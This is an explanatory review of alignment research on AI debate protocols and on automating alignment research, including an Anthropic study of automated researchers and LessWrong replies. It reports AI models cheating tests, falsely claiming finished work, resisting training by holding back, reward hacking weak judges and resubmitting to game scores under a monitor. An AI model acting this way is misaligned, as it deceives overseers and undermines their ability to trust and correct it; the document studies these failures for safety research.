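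The agenda also describes a weakness in the stability requirement. The team expected most real arguments to contain at least one unstable point. For instance, a debater might first have to interpret a vague question, and a wrong interpretation would ruin the rest of the argument. The team hoped to prove that accidental mistakes of this kind do less harm than deliberate ones, but had not done so.

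### Progress since the sketch

The proof for prover-estimator debate came out in June 2025, a month after the sketch that relied on it. Its main theorem had an error in the definition of stability, which three of the paper's authors later found and fixed. In the corrected version of July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover without needing vastly more computing power. However, the computing power required rises exponentially with the number of parts in each step, so each step can have only a few parts.

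Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) improved on this in October in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. In their version, the second debater can either win by showing that an argument is too delicate or pick one part of it to dispute. Honesty is then the best strategy on every question, not just on average, whatever the opponent does. However, it can take many debates to catch a lie. The second debater has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false part in each round, so if ρ is 4 and there are five rounds, a single debate might catch a lie only about once in a thousand attempts.

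Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol can do much better on the same problem without assuming something about how people reach their verdicts. Buhl and her co-authors had hoped that better protocols would relax the stability requirement. Researchers who still want a correct answer now have to find more stable ways of breaking up a problem or learn something useful about how people judge.

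The gap in the first claim now looks more serious. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that models can be trained to selectively resist further training, and that current frontier models sometimes reason about holding back when they know enough about their training.

Experiments with debate itself have been more encouraging. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on maths problems using verdicts from a weaker AI judge. Without an opponent, the model learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted. When a second AI criticised each answer, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Debate raised the model's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained with the correct answers.

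This worked only because the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the answer was right. Kenton and colleagues think this probably happens by default. They also used only one round of criticism, so they tested the basic idea of debate rather than the long chains of argument in the sketch.

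One round of debate may be enough for some tasks. On code and logic problems, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that one critique gave most of the benefit and that further rebuttals made no measurable difference. Debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims.

The most awkward result for the sketch comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which reports that debate helped people correct their mistakes but didn't help weaker AI models correct theirs. Buhl and her co-authors needed AI judges because people couldn't decide every debate in a long training run. The company would therefore have to show that its AI judges correct their judgments when people would, which is harder than showing that they usually give the same answers as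 people.

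## The argument about automating alignment research

The debate sketch was about whether a company could trust a very capable AI agent to do research. A leading proposal for aligning superintelligent AI is to have such agents do the alignment research. In May 2026 Bowkis and colleagues, including Buhl, argued that this could lead people to deploy a dangerous AI that they believed was safe, even if none of the agents was trying to deceive them.

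### The plan

Researchers start with an agent that they have confirmed isn't scheming, meaning that it isn't strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Many copies of it work with people on how to align a slightly more capable successor. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the successor isn't scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the successor, which then helps to assess the agent after it. The hope is that if each step is small, each agent can do the research needed for the next, all the way up to superintelligence.

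An overall safety assessment can be a safety case, a risk report, a collection of test results or one expert's judgement. Its risk estimate has to be calibrated as well as reassuring, so that about 1% of all the agents given a 1% chance of scheming turn out to be schemers. If the successor will do alignment research too, the assessment also has to cover whether anyone will be able to judge that research.

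At first, agents would write code, run experiments and monitor other models, while people chose the questions and weighed the evidence. Later, agents would invent their own methods and write more and more of the assessments. People would then be like a funding body reading reports from the projects it funds.

Bowkis and colleagues focus on the possibility that the research looks convincing but is wrong. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail. A scheming agent might sabotage the research, or nobody might find a way to align the next agent, in which case people would at least know that they had failed.

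### Tasks that people judge badly

Some research tasks have clear criteria, such as proving a theorem. Others are fuzzy, meaning nobody can say exactly what makes an answer good. A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. For example, it is hard to define what a bus looks like, but people reliably recognise one in a photograph. The paper warns about what it calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

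Alignment research is full of these because researchers can't measure alignment directly. A team improving a model's coding can train it, test it and see whether the score went up, but an alignment team can't safely put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and see what it does. They have to study stand-ins, such as honesty tests, weaker models or signals inside the network, and judge what the results imply about the real system. Even routine work involves such judgements. An agent that stress-tests a model has to decide which behaviours to look for and what counts as an example of one.

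An agent trained on flawed human ratings will learn the flaws, so its research will contain mistakes that human reviewers tend to miss. Bowkis and colleagues point to errors that developers had already reported. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished. These errors show that models will pass off bad work as good, but because they were all caught, they don't show how often models do this undetected.

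The historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which 19th-century physicists thought light travelled. They held on to the idea until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 forced them to give it up. A whole field can therefore be wrong for a long time, though one example is weak evidence of how likely this is in alignment.

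### Combining correlated evidence

An assessment can also be wrong even if every result in it is correct. Suppose an agent writes ten papers, each giving some evidence that its successor isn't scheming. Together they would be very reassuring if the evidence in each were independent. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI models work, and that theory is false, the evidence in all of them could be misleading.

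As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer has five tests for misalignment, and each one misses a misaligned system 10% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If the tests instead share a flaw that makes them all fail together 5% of the time, each test can still have a 10% miss rate, but the chance that all five miss is about 5%, or 5,000 times higher.

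Suppose also that the developer thought there was a 20% chance of misalignment before testing, and that an aligned system always passes. After five passes, a developer who assumes the tests are independent would put the chance of misalignment at about one in 400,000. Given the shared flaw, the chance is really about one in 80. Running another hundred tests with the same flaw would hardly change that.

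The numbers are easy to work out here because the example gives the size of the shared flaw, which a real developer wouldn't know. Errors can be correlated because agents have the same weights and training data, human reviewers have the same biases, and whole fields use the same methods. These correlations can also change suddenly. For example, if a new agent learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at once. Results from a few key papers would be easier to combine into an overall assessment, but a person or an agent would have to be trusted to choose the papers.

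### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Human researchers also make correlated mistakes and misjudge fuzzy questions. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why reviewers may find it harder to catch the mistakes of AI researchers:

1. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain are the ones people are least likely to notice.
2. Agents make mistakes that a person wouldn't. One might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which tells the model being tested what is going on.
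3. Copies of one model have more in common than a group of human researchers, so their errors are more correlated.
4. Agents produce far more research. This gives reviewers less time for each paper and makes it harder to see how the papers depend on each other.
5. Aligning a superintelligence may require arguments that people can't follow at all.

The first reason is the most worrying, because it would apply even to an agent that made fewer mistakes than a person. The second and fourth look easier to deal with. A reviewer who has seen one revealing file name can check for others, and cheap labour can repeat experiments as well as produce new ones. The authors don't estimate the size of these effects, and conclude only that AI research could contain more errors after review than equivalent human research.

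### Why trial and error may not help

Scientists often judge badly and still make progress, because later experiments expose their mistakes. This works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. In alignment, people might discover a mistake only after deploying the AI.

Making AI more capable doesn't have this problem to the same degree, because failures usually produce a weak model, which people notice and fix. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving gave the example of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. At one stage it seemed superhuman when it played against itself, but then a human beat it easily, so the developers changed something and tried again. Failed alignment work could produce a model that takes over. Irving imagined that both kinds of work fail 20% of the time. The company would lose one generation of models after a capability failure, but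 an alignment failure might leave nobody able to try again.

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for AISI's alignment team, describes this as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. To train an AI to make money, a company could give it a pretend trading account, then a real one, then a business to run. The feedback becomes more direct at each stage, and the risks grow but remain mostly financial and legal. The author, who thanks a "Marie" among others for comments, doubts that alignment has a similar series of steps. The direct test is to deploy a superintelligence and see whether it causes a catastrophe. The safe alternative is to reward research that looks good to people, which is what causes the undetected errors.

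The strength of this argument depends on how suddenly AI changes as it passes human level. If it changes gradually, each generation is a fairly good guide to the next, and people can correct many mistakes while they are still small. Irving accepts that developers get some evidence from current models, so they have more than one chance. But he expects a shift around human level, after which people can no longer check the work, and he thinks earlier evidence may not apply after it. The note also treats this as one of the main points of disagreement.

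### Two possible remedies

If people can't rely on correcting mistakes later, they need agents that do these tasks well the first time. Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways to train such agents.

One is generalisation, which means training an agent on tasks that people can grade and hoping that it also becomes good at those they can't. For example, a developer might want an agent that can design an experiment to show whether a model is honest. The developer could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. But if those tests don't measure honesty, the agent learns to predict the wrong thing. The developer can't easily find out, because it would have to grade the experiments the agent designs, which people are bad at.

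Irving saw generalisation fail in about 2022, when his team at DeepMind had a model called Sparrow. It was fairly good at avoiding racist statements when it answered factual questions, but when they trained it to write poetry as well, it readily wrote racist poems. Newer models generalise better, but he thinks AI companies rely on generalisation too much. The paper proposes either developing a theory that predicts when generalisation will work or getting better at grading the hard tasks.

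The other remedy is scalable oversight, which usually means breaking a hard question into easier ones, as debate does. One problem is that some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy. For example, someone might have to decide how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about a different model, and experts may disagree. Breaking up the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

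The other gap is in combining the answers. Debate was designed for claims that follow logically from their parts, but the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities that depend on each other in complicated ways. Existing methods, including the one behind Buhl's own 2025 sketch, can't combine them satisfactorily. An agent trained by debate might answer accurately about each experiment without anyone knowing how confident to be in all the answers together.

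The paper suggests several experiments. Researchers could give non-experts a task that only experts can grade, and see which kinds of oversight help them most. They could ask agents to continue real research projects that finished too recently to be in the training data. They could also have one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them.

### What automated researchers have achieved

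Bowkis and colleagues relied on reasoning, the history of science and errors reported by others, and ran no experiments of their own. An August 2026 study from Anthropic, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), is a useful comparison because it tested AI agents on real alignment work. The researchers chose ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to retrain a small model.

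The agents read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and got a score from three to five benchmarks. They could see one another's results and build on them. The researchers rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions, and kept one benchmark secret from the agents.

For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved the model's score on the secret benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate audit using simulated conversations of one, three and five turns, the retrained models scored better than the originals for almost every combination of problem and conversation length.

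Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference. The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The result is better evidence that agents can search through many methods cheaply than that they have better ideas.

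One smaller experiment closely resembled the plan that Buhl and her co-authors criticised. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for this audit, so the result is weaker evidence than a score on a secret test would be.

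A monitor detected cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agents resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. The study doesn't show how much cheating the monitor missed, though the researchers note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

These results don't contradict the May paper. Chen and colleagues chose problems with good benchmarks partly because of its argument, and say that their findings may not carry over to "open-ended, hard-to-supervise research". On Anthropic's blog, under the bolder title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, they write that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works", but fallible humans chose the benchmarks. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. Bowkis and colleagues expect this kind of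 failure when a measure is poor, but here the researchers had other tests that revealed it.

### Replies to the paper

The authors posted a summary on the discussion site LessWrong, where readers raised several objections. One reader argued that people would notice that AI research was often bad and would trust it less, so millions of AI-written papers might be worth only as much as thousands of human ones. In that reader's view, the main problem is slow progress, and overconfidence is a smaller one. This is a good objection to the idea that people will take AI research at face value. But they still have to know how much to discount it, and being equally suspicious of every paper won't show them that fifty of the papers share a flaw.

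A reader who works on testing robots and other physical AI thought the paper overstated how much of alignment is impossible to supervise. Engineers can list the situations that matter, measure how many their tests cover, and keep looking for ones they have missed, which would make part of a vague judgement measurable. The reader accepted that this wouldn't solve the problem of correlated evidence or show whether a test is relevant to alignment. The hardest cases would be systems that behave differently because someone is testing them.

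Another reader thought the problem was worse than the paper suggests. Before the 2008 financial crisis, analysts estimated the risks of mortgage investments using data from years when house prices had only gone up. They took correlations into account, but got them wrong because they relied on that data. Better methods of combining evidence wouldn't have helped, because somebody needed to question where the evidence came from. An automated research programme might have no one whose job is to do that.

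Someone else objected that the paper attacks a modest version of automation. Many people hope that AI will develop a new theory of alignment, rather than test one model after another. But the paper allows for agents that invent new theories, and a new theory would make the problem harder in one respect, because people would have to decide whether to believe it.

Carlsmith (2025) is more hopeful, arguing in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that there is "a real shot" at automating the field safely. Agents would first do a great deal of work that experiments or formal proofs can verify, which would help people automate the more conceptual research later. The August study supports the first half of this plan. The May paper is mostly about the second half. It is unclear whether success on checkable problems will produce agents that people can trust with conceptual research.

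### Irving's own bet on automation

Irving helped to describe the dangers of automating alignment research, but Resolution, the non-profit he co-founded, now plans to spend much of its money on automated research. The organisation wrote in its founding post that it is "not confident that automation will work in time", even if the AIs aren't scheming.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said that the right time to slow down AI development was "now" and that he would much prefer to have more time to work on safety. But he also said that superintelligence would most likely arrive within two to three years, and he wasn't sure that governments and companies could agree to slow down. Automating alignment research is in effect his backup plan if they don't.

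He hopes to reduce undetected errors by concentrating on mathematical theory, because a computer or a mathematician can check a proof. Researchers could then discard a bad idea if it failed either in theory or in an experiment. But a proof about a simplified model of AI applies to a real system only if the simplification is good, and judging that is another fuzzy task.
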